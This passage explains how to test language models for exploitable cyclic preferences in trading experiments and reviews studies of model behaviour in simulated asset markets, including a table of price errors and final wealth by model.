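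A higher fee can change the model's choice as well as the size of each payment. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, an older model, tended to favor the same currency as people did, but less so as doing this became more expensive. When favoring that currency would have halved the average payoff, GPT-4o did so in only 17% of sessions. A bias measured when it costs nothing may therefore cause much smaller losses than its frequency suggests.

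When people learn during a test, their average loss per offer depends on how long the test is. Suppose a person pays $3 for one lap, notices, and refuses everything afterward. The loss is $1 per offer in a test of three offers and 1 cent per offer in a test of 300. A model that gets each offer in a new conversation may lose $1 per offer in both. The person and the model look equally exploitable in the short test, but their losses per offer differ a hundredfold in the long one. Plotting the loss against the number of offers shows this difference, which a single average hides.

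The choice of items can determine the result before trading starts, and not only because closely matched items produce more cycles. When Echenique and colleagues simulated households that divided their food budgets at random, only three or four of the 494 contradicted themselves, compared with 396 of the real households, so passing that test is poor evidence of rational choice. An experimenter can check for the same problem by running the adversary against one program that accepts offers at random and another that follows a fixed ranking.

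### Comparing weaker and stronger models

A good score does not always show that a model's preferences are consistent. A weak model may misunderstand the offers and decline them all, and a strong one may recognize the coffee vouchers as a money pump from its training data. Testers can expose the first problem by including offers that any sensible trader would accept, and reduce the second by using new items and wording.

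To compare the two models fairly, the experimenter should keep these things the same:

- the adversary's program, and its budget of questions and offers
- the items, fees, stakes and control trades
- the standing instructions, including any role, which Andrews suggests fixing within each batch of questions
- the record of past trades that each model receives
- the rule for replies that neither accept nor refuse

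Reasoning is harder to equalize. Giving both models the same amount of reasoning compares them at equal effort, but a user may run the stronger one at its highest setting. Either comparison is useful if experimenters say which one they made.

Charging both models the same dollar fee doesn't make the test equally hard for them either. Alder looks safe at 50 cents only because its preferences are weak. That is a legitimate advantage when measuring how much money an owner could lose. To compare how consistent the models' preferences are, the experimenter should also test fees low enough for both to pay.

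### Good prices in one market

A model can look rational in a market without having been tested for cycles. In the Caltech-led study *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) put language models into a market that economists use to study price bubbles. Each trader starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. Cash earns 5% interest per round, and each share pays a dividend of either 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability. After 30 rounds, the experimenters buy back each share for 14 units.

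A share is therefore worth 14 throughout. Its average dividend of 0.7 is 5% of 14, the same return as on cash, and its owner gets 14 at the end. Anyone who pays more than 14 should expect to end up with less than if they had kept the cash.

Henning and colleagues filled each market with 20 copies of one model. They then ran three mixed markets, with four copies of each of the six models. For each model, the table shows the average squared difference between the price and 14 when it traded only with its own copies, and the average final wealth of its copies in the mixed markets.

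| Model | Squared price error, own market | Final wealth, mixed markets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 680 |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 671 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.10 | 688 |
| Mistral Large | 5.69 | 690 |
| Grok-2 | 17.33 | 669 |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.37 | 674 |

The average price in 19 markets of human traders had a squared error of 430, so it was typically about 21 units from 14. Even with GPT-3.5, the price was typically only about 5 units away.

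These price errors don't measure losses, because when one copy of GPT-3.5 overpays for a share, another copy receives the money. Trading never changes the total amount of cash or the number of shares, so apart from any rewards for accurate forecasts, the average copy is as rich after a bubble as it would have been without one.

The mixed markets do show which models gained money at the others' expense. An agent that never traded would have finished with the average wealth, about 679 units. Grok-2's copies finished about 10 units below that and GPT-4o's about 7 below, although prices had stayed close to 14 in GPT-4o's own market. Mistral Large, whose own market had a small bubble and a crash, finished first. The differences are small, and three markets are too few to rank the models reliably. One of the three produced a clear bubble, even though two of the models had shown almost none in their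 own markets.

The models also had to forecast prices, and good pricing didn't guarantee consistent forecasts. If a trader learns from its mistakes, its errors in one round shouldn't predict its errors in the next. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best prices but was one of the two worst models on this test, while GPT-3.5 had the worst prices and did best. Claude probably lost little of the forecasting reward, because its errors were small and any forecast within 2.5 units of the price earned the full amount.

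A small change to the market or a new set of models can also change the result. *Dissecting AI Trading* used the same cash, shares and dividends but ran 20 rounds with 14 newer models, and it did find bubbles. The agents tended to sell shares that had risen in value and keep those that had fallen. Changing the prompt made the bubbles larger or smaller.

The share in these markets has a correct price that can be calculated from the instructions, which give every number needed, including the final payment of 14. No calculation can settle a choice between one lump of sugar and three, so an agent could refuse in every round to pay 15 for the share and still pay for each trade around the coffee cycle.
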